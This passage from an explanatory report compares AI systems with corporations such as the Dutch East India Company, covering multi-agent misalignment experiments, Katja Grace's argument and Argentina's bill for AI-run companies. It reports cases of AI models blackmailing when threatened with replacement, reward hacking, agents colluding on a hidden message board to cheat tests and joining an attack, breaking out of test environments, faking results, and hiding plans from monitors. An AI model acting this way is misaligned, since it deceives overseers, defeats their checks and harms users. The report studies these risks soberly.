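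The Dutch East India Company's officers needed food and air, and many hoped to go home to the Netherlands, so they would never have knowingly made the Earth uninhabitable. That limit did not protect the people of Banda, but it matters a great deal for the risk of human extinction. An organisation made entirely of AI systems might have no such limit. It would also lack human employees, who in more fortunate places now protect people by refusing orders or calling the police.

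AI components could supply some restraint of their own. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that reliably refused to help with a massacre would be a better safeguard than Coen's soldiers were. Developers would have to make that refusal robust, though, because threats that work on executives may not work on a machine. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models behaved worse when threatened with replacement.

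### A thousand copies of one employee

A company that needs a thousand officers has to hire a mixture of people, as the VOC did when it employed both Coen and Reael. An AI developer can instead run a thousand copies of one model.

This changes the odds of keeping a plan secret. If each of a thousand people independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, somebody almost certainly will. If a thousand copies of a model each have that 1% chance but all make the same choice, the plan has a 99% chance of staying secret, the same as with one copy. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases because they receive different instructions and their answers involve some randomness, which is why o3 cheated in some attempts and not in others.

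Copying also helps the people in charge, who can test one copy thousands of times, which no employer can do with a job applicant, and can send a correction to every copy at once. On balance, copying still makes AI more dangerous than a company, because every copy will have any flaw that the tests miss, and the number of copies can grow as fast as somebody can supply computers.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence's copies to cooperate perfectly, but copies of today's models don't. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a fairly small model twelve hours on tasks such as writing faster programs and formalising proofs, and counted only the best result. An automatic scorer could recognise that result, so Miles's worry about obtuse managers didn't apply, but the diminishing returns he described still appeared. Fifty agents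 working separately achieved at least 81% of the improvement that a hundred achieved.

Small teams of agents that shared notes on a forum did better than agents working separately. On one task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. But on all four tasks where the researchers tried a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Appointing one agent as a manager to assign the work generally made teams worse.

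Copying a mind doesn't remove the problems of committees, but copies need no wages, contracts or permission to start working together. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the August 2026 finding by METR and Redwood Research that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better coordination, even if imperfect, makes AI more dangerous when the agents have harmful goals.

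### How single-minded is a company?

Companies seldom pursue one goal with all their resources, as a paperclip maximiser would. Yudkowsky observes that they sometimes fight to survive and sometimes behave as if their executives were too lazy to compete. They are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. Few use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. He suspects this is because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

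Readers of the LessWrong post *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* argued about whether companies are poor optimisers. One imagined a gym chain that earns half its revenue from members who no longer come. The chain keeps adjusting its telephone menu and tends to undo any change that leads to more cancellations, so the menu eventually becomes a maze that nobody set out to build. The post's author replied that a ruthless manager could have designed the maze deliberately, without the experiments.

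The manager might well be quicker, but the example shows that a company can become good at keeping money without having a good plan. The commenter concluded that companies are better than individuals at gaining control of resources, but worse at reaching any other outcome they might choose. The gym's method also resembles reinforcement learning, and in this respect a company looks more like the process that trains an AI system than like the finished system.

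The VOC had six chambers and quarrelling officers, so it was hardly single-minded, but it kept its spice monopoly as a goal for well over a century. An agent that consistently pursues one goal can do great harm even if it is inconsistent in most other respects.

An AI with a bad goal would be more dangerous than a company with the same goal if the AI were more coherent, because an incoherent agent wastes effort and gives people time to respond. But it isn't clear that current AI systems are more coherent than companies. OpenAI's o3, for example, hacked its rewards even though it could identify this as something users wouldn't want.

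### Looking inside and retraining

An AI is easier to inspect and correct than an employee. The Seventeen knew Coen's plans only from what he chose to write to them. AI developers can record everything a model reads and writes, examine the computations inside it, and put it in the same situation again to see what it does. They can also change its goals directly by retraining it, which no company can do to an employee.

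These advantages depend on who has access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, though the report states that any redactions important to its conclusions are marked. The investigators could learn far more about the agents than the VOC's auditors ever learned about Amsterdam's books, but in both cases the organisation under investigation held the records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

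Developers have access to a model's internals, but nobody can yet read its goals from those billions of numbers the way an auditor reads a ledger. Its written reasoning is easier to follow, but OpenAI's experiment showed that penalising a model for writing down its plans can teach it to stop mentioning them.

Retraining has a similar weakness. A Redwood Research blog post written with Westover and Khandelwal discusses the hypothesis that a well-aligned system will generally drift out of alignment if developers modify it often enough, even when they select each change for good behaviour. If their tests are fixed and unreliable, some changes will do no more than pass the tests, and these may accumulate. According to the post, this doesn't always happen. A company faces a similar problem when it promotes people on flawed performance reviews, but it can't change its employees as quickly or as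 deeply as developers can change an AI system.

Inspection and retraining make AI less dangerous than a company of similar ability, as long as somebody uses them and the system can't interfere. But they mostly address direct alignment. If the Seventeen had been able to retrain Coen, they might have made him more polite to the English, but they would have had no reason to make him give up the monopoly.

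### Good parts and bad wholes

The argument from human components depends on a company having decent parts and an AI system lacking them. If developers succeed in making well-behaved models, AI systems will have decent parts too. *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* argues that this won't be enough, because alignment is a property of whole systems. A language model that behaves well when it answers one question may not behave well when somebody puts it in a loop with internet access and lets it pursue a project for days.

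A commenter on the post noticed that this revives the comparison with companies. A company can act against its customers' interests even if every employee sincerely tries to serve them. Even if AI models are at least as well-meaning as employees, a system built from many of them could go wrong in the same way. The post's author agreed that this was a decent analogy for his point, but still disliked companies as a model of superintelligence.

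Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they compared single agents with groups of agents that worked together in different roles. In ten of the twelve tasks, an AI consultancy wrote proposals for clients with problems such as increasing a bank's profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on conduct that American regulators had alleged to be unlawful. The other two tasks were to write software.

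With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, groups of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale of how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for the model. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Another AI model gave these scores, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from groups and which from single agents. The human raters also preferred the single agents' proposals on ethics.

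In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical questions that single agents always considered. When an agent raised concerns, the others sometimes stopped emailing it and carried on without it. Work at the VOC also went ahead without the people most likely to object, but they had left their posts rather than been cut out of the correspondence.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy and in one of the two software tasks, but it was as large as before in the other. The two OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap.

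Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at the software tasks. One was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the task was deliberately designed so that it couldn't do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the average at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to choose between going over budget and leaving more patients with sepsis untreated.

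The experiment compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The other task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, even though false stories attracted more views. The table shows the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
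| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't infer a team's behavior from that of one agent, or even from that of the same team on a different task.

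Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

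Groups can also shift their judgements through discussion. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. The models answered alone, or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three. All six accepted direct harm more readily in groups. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas some of the models seemed to give less weight to breaking moral rules. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on evidence that groups of models can develop a bias in their shared conventions even if no member has it alone.

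These experiments support the claim that a group can behave badly even when each member behaves well. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since the researchers chose tasks in which safety and business goals conflict. They also suggest that AI groups may be easier to reform than companies, because researchers can rebuild the same team dozens of times and see what helps. In the sepsis task, group chat and peer review were unreliable remedies. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any agent's work, and to give every agent a written statement of the safety requirements.

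That remedy works when a team has a goal but nobody has taken responsibility for it. It wouldn't have saved the Banda islanders, because Coen had plenty of authority and their safety was not one of the company's goals.

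## Corporations have not destroyed humanity, so should AI worry us less?

For centuries, large corporations have done things that no individual could do, and humanity is still here. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses this fact to object to the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something about as bad). She replaces "AI" with "corporation" in that argument. The new version looks about as good as the original, but few people believe its conclusion.

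### Grace's substitution

Grace divides the basic case into three steps, each of which has a corporate counterpart.

| Step | AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will build them | Companies that pursue goals are useful, so people found them |
| Their goals are bad for us | Nobody can specify human values exactly, and most other goals give a system reasons to seek control | Nobody can give a company exactly human values either, and a company that wants revenue also has reasons to seek control |
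| They can take control | Superhuman systems could do so quickly, with new technology, or slowly, by gathering resources | Companies have far more brainpower and money than any individual |

Grace defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. One of her examples for the second step is an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might earn the company a lot of money for a while, then gain enough influence to harm society openly. The example works just as well if we replace the AI with the company itself.

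A few details don't carry over. For example, machine learning may produce goals that nobody intended, but this isn't evidence about companies. Grace doesn't think these details matter much, and she seems to be right about the first step, since there are other good reasons to think that companies pursue goals. The third step is more doubtful. In a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she argued that even when one person is best at a task, a company can find and use that person. But finding the best person helps little with strategy, as Yudkowsky's Go example suggests.

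An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something false. For example, the argument that a new drug must be safe because it comes from a plant would also prove that hemlock is safe. The argument fails, but the drug may still be safe. Likewise, if Grace's objection works, it shows that the basic case has a false or missing premise, but not that AI is safe.

Grace suggests three candidates for the missing premise. Companies may not have destroyed the world because they consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, because they aren't clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. She accepts that any of these might explain the difference, but says the argument for AI risk then has to mention it.

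If human members made companies safe, defenders of the argument need to show that AI systems will operate without similar restraints. If companies were too incoherent to be dangerous, defenders need to show that AI will be more coherent, which Grace doubts. She thinks an AI could plan and forecast like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, without considering every possible way to raise Walmart's profits. Such a system would have no tendency to take over the world to increase those profits.

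### Can a company outgrow humanity?

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that corporations have not destroyed humanity because their abilities are limited. A company employs only a small part of humanity, and its members only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. It therefore has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. Jenner and Treutlein expect AI systems' abilities to have much more room to grow.

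They also changed the basic case to argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some could take over, rather than asking whether a slightly superhuman AI could. Some things people want, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder. A political party might win an election with an AI that places adverts well, but once its opponents have the same AI, it will want a better one.

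This meets Grace's demand, because it adds a premise that could be true of AI and false of companies. It also fits her argument, elsewhere in the same post, that being cleverer than one person isn't enough to overpower humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So Grace could agree that companies are too weak to take over. Her remaining disagreement with Jenner and Treutlein is about how likely AI is to become strong enough.

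One reader objected that the strength needed to take over keeps rising. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably conquer it with fewer. But no single soldier can conquer a modern country, because everybody else has better weapons too. People might likewise use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check. One of the reply's authors answered that this won't help if one system improves too fast for society to adapt, and that even if progress is slower, people might gradually lose control while still legally owning everything.

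Jenner and Treutlein think economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than progress in AI.

### Governments and other checks

Another reply to Grace, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. If we expect the most powerful AI systems to be the most dangerous, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations.

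Governments have a more alarming record than corporations. They have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but according to the reply, it is plausible, though not probable, that new technology will change this.

This may also be why companies look fairly harmless. Governments don't let them own nuclear weapons, and might restrain any company that became powerful enough to rival them. The VOC, which was allowed to keep its own troops, is some evidence for this.

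Grace's objection works only if we are confident that human organisations don't pose an existential risk, and many people aren't confident of that about governments with nuclear weapons. But a nuclear war would probably start through rivalry or error and leave its participants worse off, whereas the basic case for AI risk describes an agent that takes control because this serves its goals. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for the dangers of competition than for Grace's three steps. Governments have also abolished slavery and vaccinated populations, so their worst acts alone don't show how dangerous they are. According to the reply, it is unclear whether governments' record supports the case for AI risk or undermines it.

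Some readers also rejected Grace's premise about companies. In the LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one wrote that some corporations could obviously threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check. Another asked why the same checks wouldn't work on AI. The first replied that multinational companies already find ways around tax law, and that general AI would let them apply far more intelligence to finding loopholes. This is a reasonable worry, but tax authorities could use AI to look for loopholes too.

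### Grace's position since 2022

Grace still holds the objection and is still concerned about AI. In the interview with Hear This Idea, after the replies appeared, she considered whether companies *are* taking over the world and destroying humanity, only very slowly. If so, AI would probably speed them up, because they could buy a lot of cheap thinking and use it for things that are bad for people. She said she had last roughly calculated a 19% chance that the world would be destroyed, and that her estimate might have risen since.

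Grace and Young (2024) repeated the objection in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. They also suggested that companies don't overpower people partly because people make them compete for customers and watch which ones are trustworthy, and that people could do the same with AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a longer page written mainly by Grace, describes the basic case as "suggestive but not watertight". It still calls for an explanation of why companies aren't an existential risk, and doesn't discuss the one Jenner and Treutlein had offered two years earlier.

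Grace's *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (May 2026) recommends a podcast version of what she calls her case for AI x-risk. She evidently considers the corporate comparison a gap in the argument rather than a reason to stop worrying.

### Three explanations of the same record

How much should the survival of humanity alongside companies change our minds about AI? The answer depends on why we survived. Consider three explanations:

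- Any capable entity that pursues goals is lethal, and we have been lucky with companies.
- Companies would be lethal, but their human members kept them safe.
- Imperfect goals are usually tolerable, whether or not the agent consists of people.

A reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's post, defended the second explanation much as Yudkowsky did, arguing that employees can refuse and that large conspiracies leak.

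Grace gives some reasons to believe the third. People differ in their values, even after careful thought, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe that others influence the future. An AI whose goals differed from ours about as much as other people's do might be no worse. Incentives also let us live with people whose values are much further from ours, since even very bad people usually behave acceptably when it is in their interest. Grace thinks incentives would probably work for a narrower range of goals in more capable agents.

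Suppose we give each explanation a starting probability of one third, then estimate how likely it would be, if that explanation were true, that no company had caused an existential catastrophe so far. The numbers here are invented. To update on the record, we multiply each starting probability by its estimate and divide by the sum of these products, which is about 0.663.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Product | Result |
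|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any capable goal-directed entity is lethal | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 2.5% |
| Human members kept companies safe | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 48% |
| Imperfect goals are usually tolerable | 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.330 | 50% |

The record nearly rules out the first explanation but hardly changes the relative odds of the other two. They started out equally likely, and the third is now only about 1.04 times as likely as the second (0.99 / 0.95). Making it ten times as likely would take about 56 independent histories like ours.

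These two explanations have different implications for AI. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90% if the first explanation is true, 60% if the second is, and 5% if the third is. Looking at companies would then lower our estimate of the overall risk from about 52% to 33%, but almost all of that reduction comes from abandoning the first explanation. Someone who never believed the first explanation, and was evenly divided between the other two, would go only from 32.5% to 31.9%.

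The record of companies should reassure people who thought any powerful agent with imperfect goals was bound to destroy us, but it gives very little reassurance to people who worry about AI because of how AI differs from a company.

The table omits Jenner and Treutlein's explanation. If companies were simply too weak to destroy humanity, the chance of no catastrophe is also about 0.99. If we add this as a fourth explanation and start each at one quarter, the probabilities after accounting for the record are about 32% for human members, 33% for tolerable goals and 33% for weakness. Under two of these three, we have no reason to expect a powerful AI without human members to be safe. But the three probabilities are nearly equal mostly because they started equal, so anyone with a good reason to favour one explanation should keep favouring it.

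### Only survivors can look back

If a company had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to write about it, so anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, whichever explanation is true. On a strict view, survival therefore has a probability of 1 under every explanation, given that somebody is there to observe it. The table then changes nothing, and the probability of each explanation stays at one third.

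Our survival still seems to be some evidence that corporations were not very likely to kill us, even though only survivors can observe it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if corporations had been very likely to kill us, it would be strange that they haven't.

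Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases, but we can partly avoid the problem by looking at near misses. If companies were lethal, even the worlds where humanity survived should contain some disasters that nearly ended it, and survivors would remember them. Suppose the chance of finding no such near miss is 0.2 if any capable agent is lethal, and 0.95 and 0.99 under the other two explanations. Even without counting survival itself as evidence, the probability of the first explanation falls from 33% to about 9%. Governments do worse on this test because they have had nuclear near misses.

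The words "so far" cause a separate problem. If companies do their damage slowly, a possibility Grace considered in the interview, four centuries may be too short to see the result. In that case, 0.05 is too low for the first explanation. With 0.5 instead, that explanation would keep a probability of about 20%.

### A catastrophe for whom?

The calculation considers only whether humanity as a whole survives. For the people of Banda, the catastrophe did happen when the Dutch East India Company destroyed their society. The table doesn't count this against companies because the rest of the world carried on. Much of what we know about the destruction comes from the company itself.

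The second and third explanations look worse if we ask instead whether companies have been safe for people who couldn't resist them, because neither fits what happened on Banda. A better explanation of the overall record may be that companies are tolerable only to people who have some leverage over them. This is close to Grace's point about incentives, and it is bad news if AI becomes much more powerful than we are, because we might then have no leverage over it.

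Banda is a notorious case, so it doesn't show how companies usually treat people who can't resist them. A representative sample of encounters between companies and weaker societies would show this, and it would be better evidence than humanity's survival, which is only one case.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations that the calculation did not rule out lead to different predictions about an agent with imperfect goals and no human members. One way to test them is to see what happens when a system pursues an imperfect goal harder. Grace and her critics have argued about this using pictures of faces. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI that has learned from many photographs rarely leaves it out. Grace thinks an AI might learn human values equally well, and that its small errors would probably be harmless.

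Jenner and Treutlein reply that a system that generates faces only has to produce faces like those it has seen. If a system instead searches for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, the result doesn't look like a face. They worry about a goal that matches ours in ordinary situations but goes badly wrong in unusual ones. For example, an AI meant to keep a building safe might tamper with the sensors so that everything appears fine.

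In the interview, Grace wondered why anyone would use the maximised face if they wanted the ordinary one. One interviewer suggested that a system might become powerful enough to maximise without permission, and she agreed that this would be concerning.

Researchers could train systems on a slightly wrong goal, make them pursue it harder in stages, and measure the results in a way the systems can't influence. If the results kept improving or levelled off, that would support the view that imperfect goals are tolerable. If the results improved at first and then collapsed, companies may have been tolerable only because they never pursued profit hard enough to cause a similar collapse. Researchers have already seen in tests of reward hacking that a system's score can rise while its real work gets worse, but the harm in most of these tests has been small.

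Company archives could provide some evidence about whether employees keep companies safe. If they do, researchers should find many dangerous plans that staff refused to carry out or exposed. If companies are safe because imperfect goals are usually tolerable, researchers should find few dangerous plans at all. But the archives would omit any plan that nobody dared to write down.

The most direct test would compare similar companies that differ in how much of their work AI does. If human members are the safeguard, harm should increase as AI replaces them. Suppose a fully automated company has a 30% chance of causing serious harm in its first year if the human-safeguard explanation is right, and a 5% chance if the tolerable-goals explanation is right. The probability that ten such companies would all get through the year without serious harm would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, under the first explanation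 and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, under the second. That result would therefore favour tolerable goals by about 21 to 1, far more than four centuries of ordinary companies do.

That figure assumes the ten companies are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all ran the same model. They would also be small and closely supervised, and a system may behave well only while its overseers can shut it down. Even with a perfect result, we would therefore learn much less about an AI that nobody could punish. Researchers could approach that case by gradually giving systems more power and less supervision in simulated companies, but a system that recognised the simulation might behave differently in a real company.

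## What changes when AI runs the company?

A company run by AI would have the same legal powers as any other company, but fewer people inside it who could refuse an order or go to prison. In 2026 Argentina's government proposed to allow such companies, and both supporters and critics of the proposal cited the Dutch East India Company (VOC).

### A new Amsterdam or a new Batavia

Javier Milei announced his non-human corporations in the Financial Times on 7 June 2026. They would be able to own assets, hire staff, trade abroad, sue people and donate to political campaigns, and AI could make all of these decisions. Milei compared the idea to limited liability, the legal invention behind the VOC, which let the Dutch raise money for risky voyages and helped make Amsterdam a world centre of trade and finance. He hopes non-human corporations will do the same for Buenos Aires. He also conceded, in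 a line Brakel quotes against him, that allowing "AIs to exercise independent judgement in unpredictable environments entails real risks".

The comparison with the VOC's founding in 1602 leaves out what problem a company without human directors would solve. Before the VOC, investors had no good way to fund a permanent business on the other side of the world. An AI system that is good at business can already work for an ordinary company, which can raise money and sign contracts. Removing the human directors would save their salaries and let the company act without waiting for them. That might be worth a lot if AI becomes much faster than people, but it is a smaller change than the one the Dutch made.

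Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had warned that governments might make AI systems legal persons, but he hadn't expected it to happen within months. According to Infobae, he praised Milei's determination to improve Argentina's economy and agreed that AI-run companies could create enormous wealth. But he called legal personality a "master key" that would also let AI into the financial and political systems.

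Harari's main argument is that an AI chief executive would be harder to deter from breaking the law than a human one. A human chief executive wants her company to succeed and fears bankruptcy, but she cares even more about her own freedom, so the threat of ten years in prison can stop her from breaking the law to save the company. An AI chief executive would care only about the company. Harari thinks bankruptcy would be like death to the AI, which would presumably do anything to avoid it. He compares this to the models that cheated at chess when they were losing, and asks readers to imagine the same behavior in business competition, with their country as the board.

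Harari ends with the VOC, which was a company-state. He writes that Milei hopes to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam but risks making it a new Batavia. He fears that a country that gives AI legal personality could become an "AI state", whose inhabitants live under non-human corporations and find it even harder to rebel than the Indonesians did under the VOC.

Harari's example doesn't support his point about prison very well, because the men who burned Jayakarta were human and no Dutch authority wanted to jail them. Jayakarta is better evidence for his other fear, that a company may come to govern people who have no power over it. The VOC could do this because it had soldiers and a charter that let it use them, and Milei has not proposed giving AI either one. An AI-run company in Argentina would have to gain power through money and lobbying, as the English East India Company did in Parliament.

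His claim about bankruptcy assumes that the AI identifies with the company, but it might not. A model that runs a failing company may also be running five hundred others, and may have no more reason to save this one than an accountant has to save a client. If it doesn't care whether the company survives, it won't commit crimes to save it, but the threat of closing the company won't restrain it either.

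### What the Argentine bill says

In Argentina's bill, the legal person is the company, although Harari writes as though AI systems would be legal persons. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would have rights and property and would delegate its work to a program like ChatGPT, which would have none of its own.

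This distinction matters as long as somebody can replace the AI. Shareholders who dislike how an AI manages their company can replace it, as they might dismiss a chief executive. But if the board consists of AI agents and the company has no human shareholders, nobody is left to replace it. The AI would then control the company's property about as fully as if it were the legal owner.

The automated company is one part of a 277-article bill that would replace Argentina's 1972 company law. In the original text, as El Cronista describes it, an automated company does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It has to say so in its statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. iProfesional reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found the text even allowed boards made up of AI agents.

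Under Article 14, if the company's AI injured somebody, the company would have to pay from its own assets. The article contained no provision for who would have to pay if those assets ran out.

This fits badly with the rest of the bill, which would no longer treat a company's nominal capital as much of a guarantee for its creditors. Creditors would rely instead on the company's real assets, its solvency and the responsibility of the people who act on its behalf. An automated company might have no such people, so its creditors would lose one of these protections.

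The bill treats decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) separately. A DAO's rules run as software on a shared digital ledger, and its members hold tokens instead of ordinary shares. The original text already required a DAO to name at least one human as its legal representative. Oddly, it didn't require the same of the automated company, which might have no human members at all.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying he sees no reason to think that AI-run companies would be less safe. The Buenos Aires researchers argue that they could be, because nobody can guarantee that current AI systems will follow a given goal or rule in every situation, audits and monitoring are least reliable in situations the developers didn't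 foresee, and one system can run as many copies at once. Human managers come with no guarantees either, so these points don't prove that an AI-run company would be worse. But to support his confidence, Sturzenegger would need some record of how AI-run companies behave, and there is hardly any.

### The search for a responsible person

The hearings went badly for the government. A judge and a prosecutor told senators that the law can't assign liability without an identifiable human being, according to Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas*. The Argentine Industrial Union, the country's main business lobby, asked the Senate to drop automated companies and DAOs.

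On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that the government would back down. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* calls this a 180-degree turn, because the change rules out companies with no human participation. El Cronista's sources say Sturzenegger agreed to the change and helped draft it. He had reason to compromise, since the government had recently lost a vote on land ownership after refusing to do so.

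Having AI run a company may change less than it sounds, since automated companies would need identifiable humans who are responsible for them, according to El Cronista. But La Nación reports that the responsible party could be either a natural or a legal person, and quotes Bullrich as wanting at least one legal person on the board with the expertise to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company, and if that company could also be automated, there might be no responsible human at all. The wording was still open when she spoke, so the final text could exclude this.

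Having a human representative may do little to control an AI-run company. Suppose an agency pays a retired clerk 500 dollars a month to be the responsible person for 200 automated companies, each of which makes 10,000 decisions a day. She can't review two million decisions a day, and she may not have the password that would let her stop one. A court could punish her, but her fear of punishment wouldn't change what the companies do.

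C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs* reports that more than thirty civil-society organisations raised a similar worry. They objected to a legal representative being formally responsible for decisions that a machine makes, and asked the Senate to delete the articles instead of amending them. Another option is to require that the responsible person can see and halt what the system does, though the company would lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive. The Buenos Aires researchers warn about the opposite design, in which the humans in charge are so far from the consequences that they cut supervision to save money.

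The bill was still in the Senate in October. Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November without making it law, and the government then called an extraordinary session for December. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains that in such a session Congress can deal only with matters on the president's list. Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026) lists the eleven items, which include the budget, electoral reform and illegal gambling, but not the companies bill. Unless Milei adds it, Congress can't return to it before 2027.

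### Can every corporate decision be traced to a director?

Brakel's article for the Future of Life Institute appeared twelve days after Milei's announcement. He reports three arguments for making AI systems legal persons. Rights might protect AI systems if they can suffer. Users who grow attached to a chatbot may feel it deserves rights. And personhood might settle who is responsible when an AI causes harm nobody intended, as it did for companies.

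Brakel focuses mostly on the third argument. He thinks personhood would hide responsibility instead of settling it. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take in its own name, and let it fail if things went wrong. The law currently treats AI systems as tools, so the companies that make them are responsible for them. He also doubts that taking money from an AI system, or threatening to switch it off, would affect it the way a fine or a prison sentence affects a person.

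Some of Brakel's worries concern rights that companies don't usually have. An AI with a right to free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost, and one with a vote could multiply its votes by copying itself. Brakel says that corporate personhood is much more limited than this. He is right about voting, but American companies do have free-speech rights, and in Citizens United v. FEC (2010) the US Supreme Court protected their independent spending on elections. An AI in charge of an American company could therefore use the company's free-speech rights without becoming a legal person itself.

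His most doubtful claim is that AI differs from a corporation, "whose every decision can be traced back to an identifiable human director". If this means that a director made or approved each decision, it is false. The Seventeen learned of Coen's campaigns after he had fought them. No director at Wells Fargo approved the bank's two million fake accounts. A board that votes on premises and deduces the conclusion may even adopt a view that every director rejects. And the law couldn't assign enough of the blame for the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster to any individual.

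Companies already let software make decisions that nobody reviews. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* says that thousands of companies use AI to choose staff, set prices and detect fraud, often without deciding who supervises it. A job applicant rejected by such a system can't trace the decision to a director.

A weaker version of Brakel's claim is true. An ordinary company has people with a legal duty to look after it, whether or not they made a particular decision. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to do so rarely win, because they have to show something close to bad faith. Still, the duty gives directors a reason to ask questions, and a company without human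 directors would have nobody to ask those questions.

If nobody has to answer for an AI's decisions, the law needs to assign that duty to somebody with enough control to carry it out. Better records might be enough if the problem were that nobody could trace the decisions, since a computer can log everything it does.

### Which AI did it?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, three legal scholars and philosophers, think that human responsibility is necessary but won't be enough. Their paper *How to Count AIs*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in March 2026, starts with a story set in 2030. You accept an AI assistant's offer to speed up your internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, hires some cheaper agents from another developer and consults a third company's model. Three months later the FBI tells you that your home network has been using a defence contractor's network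 without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

To hold somebody responsible, a court has to link the act to a human, such as you or one of the developers. Arbel and colleagues would require such a link for every AI action. But you didn't know about the plan, and the developers may have taken reasonable care. If AI agents work for months without close supervision, in many cases punishing a human wouldn't have prevented the harm.

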